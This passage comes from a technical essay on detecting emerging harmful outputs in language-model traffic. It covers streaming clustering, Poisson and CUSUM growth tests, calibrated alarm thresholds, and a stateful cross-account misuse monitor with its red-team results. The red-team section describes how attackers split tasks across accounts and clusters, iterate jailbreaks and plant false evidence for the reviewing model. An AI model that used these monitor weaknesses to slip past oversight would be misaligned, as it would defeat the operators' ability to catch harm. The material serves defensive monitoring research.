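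*Sketching Algorithms for Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2023) shows that if the stream arrives in random order and no single point can dominate the cost, the first segment is enough to find nearly optimal centres, which an algorithm can then use for everything that follows. A harm that begins on the tenth day violates the random-order assumption, and such an algorithm would never give it a centre.

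Sequential k-means has the same weakness. It uses the first outputs as its centres, then moves the nearest centre slightly towards each new output. If the medication advice starts later and its nearest centre represents 5,000 ordinary answers, 200 harmful outputs move that centre less than 4% of the way towards them. Ackerman and Dasgupta prove that if outputs arrive in random order, this method finds a refinement of a slightly stricter kind of nice clustering, with the same probability bound as reservoir sampling. They also prove that for any data on a line with such a clustering of at least three clusters, some order makes the method fail unless it has more centres than the smallest cluster has points.

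The algorithm in *A Constant Approximation Algorithm for Sequential Random-Order No-Substitution k-Median Clustering* (Hess, Moshkovitz and Sabato) can fail in a different way. It must decide immediately whether to make each point a centre, and it can't reverse that decision. It computes a reference clustering from an early part of the stream, then selects every later point beyond a certain distance from the reference centres. When points arrive in random order, few are that far away. The algorithm therefore keeps the k-median objective within a constant factor of the optimum, using a number of centres that doesn't depend on the length of the stream.

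If the medication advice lies beyond that distance and begins after the reference clustering ends, each of the 200 daily outputs becomes a new centre. An operator would at least notice the growing number of centres. Hess and colleagues expect their guarantee to weaken gradually if the order is only roughly random, but leave the analysis to future work. They cite an earlier proof that, when data arrive in the worst order, no algorithm of this kind can achieve a constant factor unless the data have some special structure or the algorithm selects a number of centres proportional to the length of the stream.

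### Measured effects of order

*An Online Hierarchical Algorithm for Extreme Clustering* (2017) compares results when data arrives in random order with results for two harder orders. One takes a point from each class in turn. The other presents all of one class before starting the next, which most resembles an emerging cluster. The paper's method, PERCH, builds a tree of clusters as points arrive. PERCH did worse when the data came class by class, but its results fell much less than those of the other methods. A version of k-means that chose its centres from the first batch and could not replace them later did significantly worse in that order.

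In a more recent test, described in *Compact-Memory LLM Agents via Online Max-Member Clustering and Atom-Aware Packing*, Geng, Wang and Yuan (2026) clustered pieces of 208 AI agent transcripts as they arrived. A language model then answered questions using text retrieved from the clusters. They shuffled the pieces into several orders and measured how much the share of correct answers varied. With online k-means, the standard deviation between orders was 12% of the average score when the model could read about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) of retrieved text, and 15% at the largest limit. With their own clustering rule, it was between 1% and 2%. At the smallest limit, both methods were stable.

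Geng and colleagues' rule adds a piece to the nearest cluster if it is similar enough to either the cluster's average or any one of its stored members. They think this prevents the fragmentation that online k-means suffers when pieces arrive in an unlucky order. But their method also had no limit on the number of clusters, whereas k-means could use only 16, and it arranged the retrieved text differently. When they gave k-means the same arrangement, its scores ranged only from 0.258 to 0.270 across three arrival orders. The large variation under the original arrangement may therefore be due as much to that arrangement, or to one unlucky order, as to the clustering.

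The test also measured correct answers rather than correct clusters. Matching against single members is also risky for a monitor, because one ambiguous answer in an ordinary cluster could lead it to add the harmful advice to that cluster.

### Online k-means

Bhattacharjee and colleagues make no assumption about the order in which outputs arrive. In their online version of k-means, the loss for each output is its squared distance to the nearest centre that existed before it arrived. A monitor does something similar when it checks whether a new output resembles earlier ones.

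Some of this loss is unavoidable. Even a monitor that had stored every earlier output would incur the squared distance from each new output to the nearest earlier one. Summed over the stream, this gives

Λ = Σ d(xₜ, {x₁, …, xₜ₋₁})².

An algorithm could do better only by guessing where future outputs will appear, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that this does not help in general. Given any infinite set of distinct points and any algorithm that always has fewer centres than the number of points it has read, they can construct a stream of points in or arbitrarily close to that set. The algorithm's expected loss on this stream is at least a constant fraction of Λ.

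Detection is still possible because a monitor only has to identify similar outputs after the first harmful one, not predict the first. But a large Λ alone doesn't reveal an emerging cluster. If each of the 10,000 daily strays is at least 0.63 from everything earlier, together they add at least 4,000 to Λ. The first medication output might add 0.4, and later ones add less because they resemble it.

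Bhattacharjee and colleagues also give an algorithm whose total loss is at most a constant times the sum of Λ and the loss of the best k fixed centres chosen in hindsight. Up to a constant, it uses k·log⁶(n/δ) centres after n outputs, where δ is the permitted probability of failure. These bounds are too loose for the example service. With 10 million outputs and δ = 0.01, the logarithmic factor alone is about 80 million, more than the number of outputs. The proof's constants allow a loss of 8Λ plus 268 times the best loss. If the best average squared distance is 0.16, the bound allows an average of more than 42, although the largest possible squared distance is 4.

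In a simple example from the paper, a monitor has room for three centres and always keeps the three latest outputs, while the traffic rotates through four equally distant kinds of output, A, B, C and D. After A, B and C, the monitor drops A to make room for D, and the next output is A. Every output therefore looks new, even though the stored centres are always a good summary of the past by the usual k-means measure. A real monitor could make the same mistake with topics that return each week, such as the Monday quiz. The algorithm of Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoids this by rarely deleting centres.

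The algorithm's guarantee holds even for a stream designed by someone who knows the algorithm, but that person must fix the whole stream before the algorithm starts. The algorithm selects centres partly at random, and the proof assumes that the stream doesn't depend on those choices. If users change their prompts after seeing which accounts the operator has blocked, the guarantee no longer applies.

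## Deciding when a new cluster deserves an alarm

Most new clusters have ordinary causes, such as an election or the phone release described earlier. Another common cause is a business whose software starts sending the model the same template 20,000 times a day, changing only the order number.

The template is the most awkward of these because it is tight, large and sudden, which makes it an ideal new cluster by any geometric measure. The medication advice is more varied and would rank far below it. Counting accounts as well as outputs helps reviewers recognise a template, which usually comes from one customer, but harmful outputs can also come from a single customer.

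Customer support data shows how often ordinary changes produce new clusters. *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (Pattnayak, Chowdhuri and colleagues, 2026) clusters the problems raised in 90,048 support chats at a cloud provider. The system keeps problems that fit no cluster in a pool until a language model finds at least ten similar ones, which then form a new cluster. These clusters reveal new kinds of issue, such as those that come with new features. Over 90 days the system also split 61 clusters that had become too broad. The most splits, 15, were in data services, where the provider had been adding features quickly. The researchers were not looking for harm, so they did not measure what share of the clusters was harmless.

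A new cluster may cover an old subject. Parker and Khan (2015), in *Detecting and Tracking Concept Class Drift and Emergence*, point out that an existing class can drift and form a second dense region. For example, if a model update shortens all answers about tablets, those answers may move far enough from their old cluster to look like a new one.

Judging harm requires reading text, so it makes sense to test every cluster for newness first and read only from those that pass.

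### Holding unexplained outputs in a buffer

One way to test for newness is to set aside outputs that fit no known cluster and look for groups among them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compare each output with the known clusters. If it fits none, put it in a buffer.
2. When the buffer holds enough outputs, cluster them.
3. Promote any group that is tight, separate from the known clusters and large enough.
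4. Keep the other outputs for later attempts, and delete them when they are too old.

DenStream's outlier micro-clusters serve a similar purpose, but a buffer keeps the individual points, so the monitor can regroup them as more arrive.

An early version is ECSMiner, which Masud, Gao and colleagues (2009), in *Classification and Novel Class Detection in Concept-Drifting Data Streams under Time Constraints*, built to sort a stream into known classes and notice new ones. It keeps six classifiers trained on different parts of the stream, each with its own set of spheres around the training data. A point enters the buffer only if it lies outside all the spheres. ECSMiner then calculates

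score = (D_known − D_buffer) / max(D_known, D_buffer),

where D_buffer is the average distance to the nearest q points in the buffer and D_known is the average distance to the nearest q points of the closest known class. If a stray output is on average 0.4 from its neighbours in the buffer and 0.8 from the nearest known class, it scores 0.5. ECSMiner announces a new class when more than q points have positive scores according to all six classifiers. The default q is 50.

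With decision trees as the classifiers, ECSMiner missed 1.0% of the points from new classes in a set of network intrusion records and 0.2% in a set of forest data. It mistook points from known classes for new ones 0.9% of the time in the network records and 3.0% of the time in the forest data. These conditions were easy compared with a chatbot's traffic. About 12,000 of the first 100,000 forest records belonged to new classes, whereas the medication advice is one output in 50,000. Even at the lower rate of 0.9%, false detections would total about 90,000 outputs a day.

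ECSMiner is also designed to receive the correct label of every point after a delay. On a larger version of the intrusion data, Parker and Khan found that its overall accuracy fell from 94% with every point labelled to 20% with one in 1,000 labelled. A company that labels 1,000 of its 10 million daily outputs labels one in 10,000, a tenth of that lower rate.

de Faria, de Leon Ferreira Carvalho and Gama (2016), in *MINAS*, removed the need for continuing labels. Their algorithm needs a labelled set only at the start, and describes both known and new classes with micro-clusters. It accepts a group from the buffer if the group has a minimum number of members and its centre is farther from the nearest known centre than the group's own spread. It then decides whether the group is a new pattern or an extension of a known class. In one version, a group counts as an extension if its centre lies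 within 1.1 times the spread of the nearest known micro-cluster.

That last decision is risky for a safety monitor. Suppose the harmful medication advice has a spread of 0.4, and its centre is 0.45 from a micro-cluster of ordinary medical answers with a spread of 0.5. It passes the first test because 0.45 is more than 0.4. But 0.45 is also less than 0.55, so MINAS labels it an extension of the ordinary answers. An operator should send extensions to the harm test as well.

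MINAS (de Faria et al.) handles recurring topics better than DenStream. It moves micro-clusters that have stopped receiving points to a "sleep memory", and compares each new group with them before labeling it new. The Monday quiz would then reactivate its old micro-cluster instead of triggering a new alarm every week.

Two recent systems apply the same method to language models, although neither was built for harm monitoring. *UniMem* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to decide when an AI agent should learn a recurring task permanently. Requests that match no known task go into a buffer. When the buffer holds 1,600 requests, the system clusters them, removes outliers and creates a permanent unit for each group that still has at least 50 members and passes a similarity test. In a stream with 100 new tasks, it created 76 units. Ten tasks had only ten examples each and stayed in the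 buffer, as intended, and several others were merged into known tasks they resembled. Such merging does little damage in an agent's memory, but in a monitor it could hide a new cluster of harmful advice.

*SAGE* (Wei, Wu and Zhang, 2026) collects questions that a model answers badly and fine-tunes the model on each group of them. It clusters the questions repeatedly and accepts groups only when successive clusterings largely agree. A monitor could use the same test to avoid alarms about groups that disappear when the data is clustered again. However, *SAGE* finds bad answers by comparing them with known correct ones, which a monitor doesn't have for live traffic.

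These systems need different settings for a service with 10,000 strays a day. ECSMiner deletes buffered points after 2,000 further arrivals, which takes 17 seconds at 10 million outputs a day. The medication outputs arrive about seven minutes apart. A buffer of 1,600 strays would contain about 31 medication outputs, too few to meet a minimum of 50. Collecting 50 takes six hours, during which about 2,500 other strays arrive. A buffer that holds all of these takes about 10 MB, so memory does not limit its size. But the buffer, like the needle method, misses outputs that are close enough to a known cluster to be assigned to it.

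### Testing one cluster for growth

If harmful outputs join a known cluster, the remaining sign is that the cluster grows faster than usual. Suppose a centre normally receives 200 outputs a day, the average for 50,000 centres, or 8.33 an hour. If outputs arrive independently at a constant average rate, the hourly count follows a Poisson distribution:

P(count = n) = e^(−λ) λⁿ / n!, with λ = 8.33.

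The test calculates the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one, assuming the normal rate. For 20 or more outputs in an hour, the probability is about 1 in 2,400. This would be strong evidence if we were monitoring only one cluster, because chance alone would produce such a count only about once every 100 days.

But a monitor that checks 50,000 clusters every hour runs 1.2 million tests a day. If each test has a 1 in 2,400 chance of a false alarm, the monitor will average 500 false alarms a day. To average one a day, that chance must fall to about 1 in 1.2 million, which raises the hourly threshold from 20 outputs to 26. Correlation between the clusters' counts doesn't change these averages, because the expected number of false alarms is the sum of the tests' probabilities.

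The stricter threshold makes the test slow. If the medication advice adds 200 outputs a day to the centre, its rate doubles to 16.67 an hour, and only about 2% of hours reach 26. The average wait is 49 hours, by which time about 400 people have received the advice. The wait is long because the test uses each hour's count separately. Ten consecutive hours with 17 outputs each are very unlikely at the normal rate, but they don't raise an alarm because none of them reaches the threshold.

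A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, carries evidence over from one hour to the next. To look for a rate that has risen to r times normal, the monitor keeps one number per cluster, S, and updates it every hour:

S_new = max(0, S_old + n ln r − (r − 1)λ),

where n is the latest hourly count. For a doubling, each output adds ln 2, or 0.69, and each hour subtracts 8.33. At the normal rate, S falls by an average of 2.6 an hour and stays near zero. At the doubled rate, it rises by 3.2 an hour.

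S measures how much better the higher rate fits the counts since S was last zero than the normal rate does. It is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, the probability of those counts at the higher rate divided by their probability at the normal rate. If nothing has changed, the chance that such a ratio ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The test restarts whenever S returns to zero, so this limit applies to each start separately. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing method that uses the same rule within a single conversation, with a classifier's scores in place of counts.

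With α at 1 in 1.2 million, the alarm threshold for S is ln(1,200,000), or about 14. Each new start takes at least an hour, so a cluster at its normal rate averages at least 1.2 million hours between false alarms, and 50,000 clusters together produce at most about one false alarm a day. If a cluster's rate doubles, S reaches 14 in about five hours, after about 40 people have received the advice.

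The table compares the two tests for several increases, with each CUSUM set to look for the increase in question.

| Normal rate | Increase | Average wait, hourly count | Average wait, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 a day | 400 a day (tripled) | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 200 a day | 200 a day (doubled) | 49 hours | 5 hours |
| 200 a day | 100 a day | 75 days | 16 hours |
| 5,000 a day | 200 a day | 9 years | 3.5 days |

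CUSUM also scales better to more clusters because its threshold grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests. Ten times as many clusters would raise the threshold from 14 to 16.3, adding less than an hour to the time needed to detect a doubling.

Either test can easily detect an increase in a cluster that used to be almost empty. If the cluster normally receives one output a day, four in one hour are enough for an alarm, and the medication advice would usually add that many in its first hour.

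The last row of the table is far too optimistic for real traffic, because it assumes that the monitor's estimate of the normal rate is exact. The expected rate should at least vary with the time of day, the day of the week and the service's total traffic. CUSUM adds up small errors in that rate just as it adds up small increases. If the true rate is 4% above the estimate, a false alarm comes after three and a half days.

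Outputs also arrive in bursts, because people share prompts and retry failed requests. If bursts double the standard deviation of the hourly counts, the threshold of 26 is only about three standard deviations above the average. Even if the counts followed a bell curve, there would then be about 1,800 false alarms a day. An operator should therefore set thresholds by running the test on several months of past counts. Tests that compare whole windows of traffic avoid checking each cluster separately, but they are less sensitive to small groups.

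None of these corrections removes the phone or the election. Those clusters really are growing, so the growth test is right to report them.

### Judging whether the cluster is harmful

The simplest test for harm is to average the existing classifier's scores over the cluster. The average can reveal a harm too faint to detect in single outputs, as in the earlier example where harmless outputs averaged 0.10 and harmful ones 0.20. This test works poorly for mixed clusters. If 200 harmful outputs are grouped with 5,000 harmless ones, the average rises only from 0.100 to 0.104.

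A cluster's highest score isn't diluted in this way, but it depends on the cluster's size. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10, the highest of 200 harmful scores is about 0.47 on average, and the highest of 5,000 harmless scores is the same only because there are more of them. An operator who uses the highest score should compare it with the highest scores of clusters of similar size.

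Both measures miss whatever the classifier misses, and it wasn't trained on the new harm. A language model given the operator's written policy may do better, because it can flag advice to stop taking heart tablets as dangerous without labelled examples. Running the model on all 10 million outputs would be expensive, but running it on ten samples from each promoted cluster is affordable.

How many samples the judge needs depends on what share of the cluster is harmful. If half the members are harmful, ten random samples almost certainly include one. If 200 of 5,200 are harmful, ten samples include one only 32% of the time, and reaching a 95% chance takes 77 samples. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, and the operator raises an alarm when any of the ten samples is flagged, nearly 10% of harmless clusters cause an alarm. Requiring two flagged samples reduces this to 0.4% if the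 judge's mistakes are independent, but mistakes on similar texts often aren't.

A person should read samples from a new cluster before the company blocks anything. Reviewers who can read 1,000 outputs a day can check 100 clusters a day by reading ten samples from each.

Scoring every output separately would give those reviewers far more work. With a false positive rate of 1%, a classifier flags about 100,000 harmless outputs a day. Even if it caught all 200 harmful ones, only one flag in 500 would be correct. Suppose instead that 500 clusters a day pass the newness and growth tests, one of them harmful, and that the judge wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers then receive about six clusters, including the harmful one if the judge catches it. If the judge wrongly flagged 10%, they would still receive only about 51 clusters, or 510 samples. The figure of 500 clusters is an assumption,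 and clustering helps only if the harmful outputs form a cluster that the earlier steps can find.

A classifier that ranks outputs well may still be a poor basis for alarms. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites tests on four sets of agent tasks in which strong ranking did not guarantee useful first alerts at low false alarm rates. This can happen because ranking measures average over all possible thresholds, while a large service can use only the strictest ones.

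### Thresholds with a guaranteed false alarm rate

An operator still has to choose the score at which the classifier or judge raises an alarm. Schirmer and colleagues study risk control, a way to choose this score with a statistical guarantee. Their monitor follows one answer or conversation as it develops. At each step, a second model, the verifier, estimates the probability that the text so far is safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a threshold.

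To set the threshold, the operator collects conversations with known labels. For each possible threshold, the operator measures the false alarm rate R, the share of the n safe conversations that would cause an alarm. The method then selects the highest threshold for which

n/(n + 1) × R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the false alarm rate the operator is willing to accept. With 999 safe conversations and ε = 1%, at most nine may cause an alarm. The guarantee is that the false alarm rate on new conversations is at most ε on average over possible calibration sets. A stricter version keeps the rate below ε for all but a small fraction δ of calibration sets, but usually needs more data.

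Schirmer and colleagues tested this on mathematical problems and on conversations in which people tried to obtain harmful answers. False alarms stayed within the chosen limits. The single threshold was competitive with more complex sequential tests and raised alarms earlier, after about half of an incorrect mathematical solution. Its success depended heavily on the verifier. The monitor caught nearly all harmful outputs with a verifier trained for the data set, but fewer than 80% on a different set of conversations with Llama Guard, a general safety classifier.

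In one experiment, the limits on false alarms ranged from 5% to 50%. Those values are reasonable for comparing methods, but at 10 million outputs a day, a 5% limit could allow 500,000 false alarms daily. Lower limits need more labelled safe examples (n), because the term 1/(n + 1) must not exceed the limit ε. A limit of 1% needs at least 99 safe examples, and a limit of 1 in 1.2 million needs about 1.2 million, even if none of them causes a false alarm. Risk control therefore suits the harm judgement better than it suits the hourly growth tests.

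The guarantee also requires the calibration examples and the new traffic to be exchangeable, meaning they come from the same distribution and their order carries no information. Traffic that changes over time breaks this assumption. Suppose a hospital group becomes a customer and adds 500,000 harmless clinical answers a day, of which the verifier wrongly flags 10%. The service's false alarm rate rises from 1% to about 1.4%, and a third of all false alarms now come from that customer. Regular recalibration on fresh random samples would correct the threshold, but only after the traffic has changed.

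The method can use labelled harmful examples to limit missed detections instead of false alarms. Drift is a bigger problem here, because an emerging harm is by definition missing from those examples. A threshold that catches 95% of known harms might miss all of the medication advice.

An operator could apply the same calculation to whole clusters, though Schirmer and colleagues did not test this. The calibration examples would be clusters that reviewers have already cleared. If reviewers clear 100 a day, they could collect the minimum for a 1% limit in about a day. With 500 candidates a day, that limit allows about five false alarms a day. But the exchangeability assumption is even harder to satisfy for new clusters than for ordinary conversations, because last month's harmless clusters may be about an election and next month's about a new phone.

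## A complete monitor tested on simulated traffic

The monitor that Brown and colleagues published in May 2026 combines most of the parts described so far. It embeds each request, assigns it to a cluster and adds up signs of suspicion within the cluster, so that a language model can review related requests together. It targets cyber misuse that one attacker spreads over several accounts, which is a narrower problem than the medication example. The same group had already built tests for this kind of problem in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025). There, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues argued that attackers can get help with a dangerous task by asking for small, harmless-looking pieces of it in many independent queries. A standard monitor scores one conversation at a time, so it cannot put the pieces together.

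### One request through the monitor

The monitor handles a request as follows:

1. A local monitor, which reads only the current conversation, gives the request a suspicion score.
2. An embedding model turns the request and its context into a point.
3. The monitor compares the point with the centroid of every current cluster. If the nearest centroid is similar enough, the request joins that cluster. Otherwise it starts a new one.
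4. Each cluster has a buffer of earlier suspicious contexts, stored with their scores and session identifiers. The monitor ranks these by score and takes the k highest.
5. If neither the request nor the cluster has gathered enough suspicion to pass a threshold, the request goes ahead. Otherwise a language model reviews it.
6. The language model reads a summary of the cluster and the k saved contexts, most suspicious first, and allows or denies the request.

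Ranking the contexts keeps thousands of ordinary ones from outweighing a few suspicious ones, as they would in an average over the whole cluster. Suppose a cluster's score is the average of its five highest suspicion scores, with empty places counted as zero. The monitor escalates a cluster when its score reaches 0.35, and a single request when its own score reaches 0.80. If five accounts each send one request that scores 0.40, the cluster's score is 0.32 after the fourth request and 0.40 after the fifth, so the monitor then sends all five to the language model together.

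The top-k rule, like a cluster's highest score, has the weakness of depending on the cluster's size. If harmless scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the five highest of 200 average about 0.33 and the five highest of 5,000 about 0.43. With a threshold of 0.35, the larger harmless cluster would usually trigger a review and the smaller one often would not. The language model can still clear the larger cluster, but every review takes time and money.

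Brown and colleagues instruct the language model to give most weight to evidence that recurs across sessions, and less to repetition within one session. They tell it to deny a request if several sessions together form a coherent attack, or if one request contains a concrete offensive step and the conversation was already suspicious. A mention of vulnerabilities or patching is not enough for a denial. They warn in the instructions that this policy is deliberately conservative and can block legitimate defensive work. They also tell the model to treat the saved transcripts as untrusted data, because an attacker may have written part of them.

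### Cost of comparing and reviewing requests

The amount of computation in step 3 grows in proportion to the number of clusters. With 50,000 clusters and embeddings of 1,024 numbers, each request takes about 51 million multiplications. Ten million requests a day is an average of 116 a second, or about 6 billion multiplications a second, which one server can manage.

Brown and colleagues compare this with rebuilding the clusters from every pair of centroids, which takes about 25,000 times as many comparisons per request when there are 50,000 clusters. In their runs with the most harmless traffic, the measured computation stayed close to the proportional prediction. Few operators would rebuild after every request, though, so the comparison shows that assigning requests to clusters takes little computation, but not that it is more efficient than rebuilding once an hour.

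The language model is the slow part of the monitor, but most requests need only the local score and the search for a cluster. Brown and colleagues report negligible extra latency for about 99% of traffic. At 10 million requests a day, the other 1% would be 100,000 requests, and those users have to wait because the monitor decides before the request goes ahead. A monitor for the medication advice could let the answer through and review the cluster a few minutes later, but a few more people would receive the advice first.

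### Detection rates

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated traffic from coding agents and web tasks, mixed with attacks that spread one harmful task over several accounts. The traffic had either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. They ran each test five times and chose the thresholds using data kept separate from the test traffic.

In the table, recall is the share of attack campaigns the monitor caught, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations it flagged. "Stateful" means the full monitor with its memory of earlier requests.

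| Harmless per harmful conversation | Monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard, best setting | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The memory helps. At 10 to 1, even the strictest stateful setting caught 6 percentage points more campaigns than the standard monitor, with fewer false positives. At 100 to 1, the stateful monitor reached 85.0% recall with less than half the false positives the standard monitor needed.

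Brown and colleagues write that the advantage persists but narrows when harmless traffic grows very large. The table does not show the narrowing directly. The gap is 11 points at 1.47%, larger than at 10 to 1, but the settings have different false positive rates, so the gaps are not comparable.

The top-k rule should produce some narrowing, because more harmless traffic means larger clusters, and larger clusters have higher top scores by chance. The operator then has to raise the threshold, so an attack needs more pieces in one cluster to exceed it.

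Real traffic is likely to contain far less harm than either test. If there are 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, a false positive rate of 1.47% flags about 1.5 harmless conversations for every harmful one in the traffic. At 50,000 to 1, the ratio in the medication example, the same rate flags 735. An operator with that much harmless traffic would need a much lower rate, and the published figures don't show how many campaigns the monitor would still catch at that rate. The rate may also differ for customers who do security work, because testing their own systems resembles an attack much more closely than ordinary coding does.

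### Ordinary users who look coordinated

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* gives another reason to expect detection to get harder as harmless traffic grows. Model extraction means collecting a model's answers to train a rival model on them. The study's main finding is that a monitor that looks for unusual groups of accounts can catch an extraction campaign only when no innocent group looks as coordinated in the same week. Ordinary users can look coordinated when hundreds of students send in the same homework before a deadline, or when a company's scripts send one template from several accounts.

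On 17 weeks of real chat data not used in the design, the detectors caught simple extraction campaigns in 86–100% of weeks and raised false alarms in about 2% of weeks without a campaign. But the colluding accounts made up a large share of each test population, 14–50% in most of the study's tests. When their share was 2.5% or less, no detector caught the campaigns reliably while keeping false alarms low. A harmless team running a standard mathematics test from ten accounts also set off the alarm about as often as real extraction did.

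Brown and colleagues' monitor still caught most campaigns when about 1% of conversations were harmful. The two results are hard to compare directly because one study counts accounts and the other counts conversations, and the attacks differ. But the suspicion score probably explains much of the difference. Although students with the same homework form a tight cluster in both systems, their requests score low for cyber misuse, so the language model has little to review.

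A shared feature can also make a very large campaign easy to link. According to *The Limits of Query Monitoring*, the largest extraction campaign Anthropic had reported by September 2026 used more than 3,500 accounts for over 151 million exchanges in three months. Anthropic linked the accounts by the one fixed prompt they all used. Another campaign relayed almost 300,000 requests from real customers through 5,380 accounts, or about six requests per account per day. If such requests match ordinary users' requests statistically, no monitor based only on the requests can tell them apart.

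### Time to detection

Brown and colleagues also measured time to detection, which is the number of attacker turns before the monitor flags a harmful one. It is zero if the monitor denies the first harmful turn, and equals the full length of the attack if the monitor misses the campaign altogether.

At 100 to 1, the figure the paper labels TTD99 was 25.4 harmful steps for the stateful monitor, at 85.0% recall, and 37.2 for the standard monitor, at 68.3% recall. The stateful monitor's figure is 32% lower, which the paper's abstract describes as catching attacks 30% earlier.

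That description is probably too generous, because the measure mixes speed with recall. Suppose every campaign lasts 40 turns, a missed campaign counts as 40, and two monitors each take 10 turns to detect the campaigns they catch. A monitor that catches 85% of campaigns averages 14.5 turns and one that catches 68% averages 19.6, although they are equally fast when they catch one. The problem is worse if TTD99 is the 99th percentile, as the notation suggests. Both monitors missed far more than 1% of campaigns, so the 99th percentile would mostly reflect the lengths of the campaigns they missed. An operator would learn more from two numbers, the share of campaigns caught and the typical delay among those caught.

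A monitor's delay can also look short because some of its flags come too early. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) counts a flag as well timed only if it comes between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. Its tests covered 17 monitor configurations and about 6,200 transcripts. On tasks split into harmless-looking parts, the paper's proposed monitors separated harmful transcripts from harmless ones well, with an AUC of 0.95 (the chance that a randomly chosen harmful transcript scores higher than a harmless one). But every monitor did poorly at placing its first flag between commitment and completion, an interval that was typically ten messages long.

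Pramod and colleagues studied single transcripts, so their result doesn't directly measure a monitor that works across accounts. It does suggest that a monitor's ability to rank whole attacks well is weak evidence of good timing. Clusters add another problem, because the request that triggers the review may come from someone other than the attacker. If the buffer already holds five suspicious contexts from one attacker, an innocent developer who asks something similar may have to wait for a decision.

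### The red-team exercise

For two months, six red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its faults, tried to defeat successive versions of the monitor. They produced more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user identifiers. They knew much more than real attackers usually would, because they had full access to the safeguard, including the suspicion scores and cluster assignments. They could also clear the monitor's memory and start again.

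The exercise exposed two weaknesses. The first was that related activity could be split between neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. In the earlier example, five requests in one cluster give it a score of 0.40. If three of them land in one cluster and two in another, the scores are 0.24 and 0.16, and neither reaches the threshold of 0.35. Brown and colleagues changed the monitor to match each request to a set of related clusters instead of a single centroid. Pooling the two clusters restores the score to 0.40. But pooling also raises the top scores of harmless clusters, so the operator has to limit how many clusters count as related.

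The second weakness was that ambiguous examples stayed in memory too long and caused false positives. Students in a security course might leave a few contexts with scores of 0.40 in a buffer, and every later student question that joins that cluster would then trigger a review. The repaired monitor removes duplicates, sorts the remaining contexts by suspicion and sends the language model only the top k (here five). Removing duplicates stops one repeated exercise from filling all five places. An old example with a high score could still keep its place, so an operator might also let scores fade with age, as DenStream does with the weights of its micro-clusters.

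The monitor also helped against jailbreaks, which Brown and colleagues had not expected. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. People who develop one tend to try many variants, and these fall into the same clusters even when the people switch accounts. The monitor flagged these attempts more often as related activity built up across sessions. Within one conversation, the flagging rate rose as the earlier text grew from under 2,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 8,000, and then stopped rising.

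The monitor also caught 528 of 644 sessions (82%) in which red-teamers tried to mislead the reviewing model with false evidence, and all 29 in which they split a task within one conversation. Even if those 29 sessions were independent, the true miss rate for split tasks could be as high as 10%. The figures come from a small group of people attacking a monitor that kept changing, so they are a poor estimate of how the final version would do against other attackers. Finding and repairing the two weaknesses was probably more useful than the percentages. Brown and colleagues conclude that an attacker who works hard enough can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

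### Would it find the medication advice?

The monitor would probably miss the medication advice because no part of it checks for new clusters. A new cluster reaches the language model only if the outputs in it already look suspicious. A local monitor trained on cyber misuse would score the medication advice close to zero, so the cluster could grow to any size without being reviewed.

A general harm classifier would help only a little, because the highest scores among 200 harmful outputs would again be about the same as those among 5,000 harmless ones. An operator who wants to find new kinds of harm should therefore also have the language model review any cluster that is new or growing faster than usual.

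Brown and colleagues did not test accidental failures. Their attackers wanted to avoid detection, whereas a model that starts to give bad medical advice doesn't vary its wording to evade a monitor, so its outputs should be easier to cluster. But the monitor embeds requests with their context, and users' requests for advice contain nothing suspicious, which could make these failures harder to detect. Only a test on model failures could show which effect is stronger.

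Memory is a smaller concern. In the tests, storage grew in proportion to the number of clusters. The monitor sometimes merges clusters, somewhat as DBSTREAM does, but no theorem limits their number. If each of the 10,000 daily strays opened a cluster and the operator deleted none, every request would take about 74 times as many comparisons after a year. A fixed cap on the number of clusters would prevent this, but the operator would then have to choose which ones to lose.

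The thresholds are also specific to the simulated traffic. Brown and colleagues tuned them on held-out data, which avoids fitting them to the test itself, but that data came from the experiment and not from a real service. A company would have to tune them again on its own traffic, and would have few confirmed multi-account attacks to use.

### Other tests of memory across sessions

Two other studies support the idea of keeping only the most suspicious material, although neither repeats the experiment. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared three ways of finding attacks that run over many sessions. One judged each session separately, another gave a language model the complete log, and the third kept a buffer of the 50 highest-ranked messages. On attacks rewritten so that no single session revealed them, the first two lost roughly half of their recall, while the buffer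 kept its recall.

The model's failure with the complete log is more surprising, since the log contained everything in the buffer and fitted easily within the model's input limit. Irrelevant text apparently made the attack harder to recognise. A small memory may therefore improve detection as well as reduce cost. Azarafrooz calls the buffer a coreset, but unlike the coresets described earlier, it has no guarantee about clustering cost. The test also used only two sets of 54 scenarios and models from one developer.

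*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) found a similar gain on 336 scenarios. Judging each session separately caught 44.6% of attacks. Judging a buffer of the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions caught 72.0%, at nearly the same precision (the share of flags that were correct). The paper's own method, also called Magnet, keeps a checklist of the components of each known kind of attack and ticks off those that a user has obtained. It caught 75.0%. If half the scenarios were attacks, the gap between 72.0% and 75.0% is about five scenarios and could easily be due to chance.

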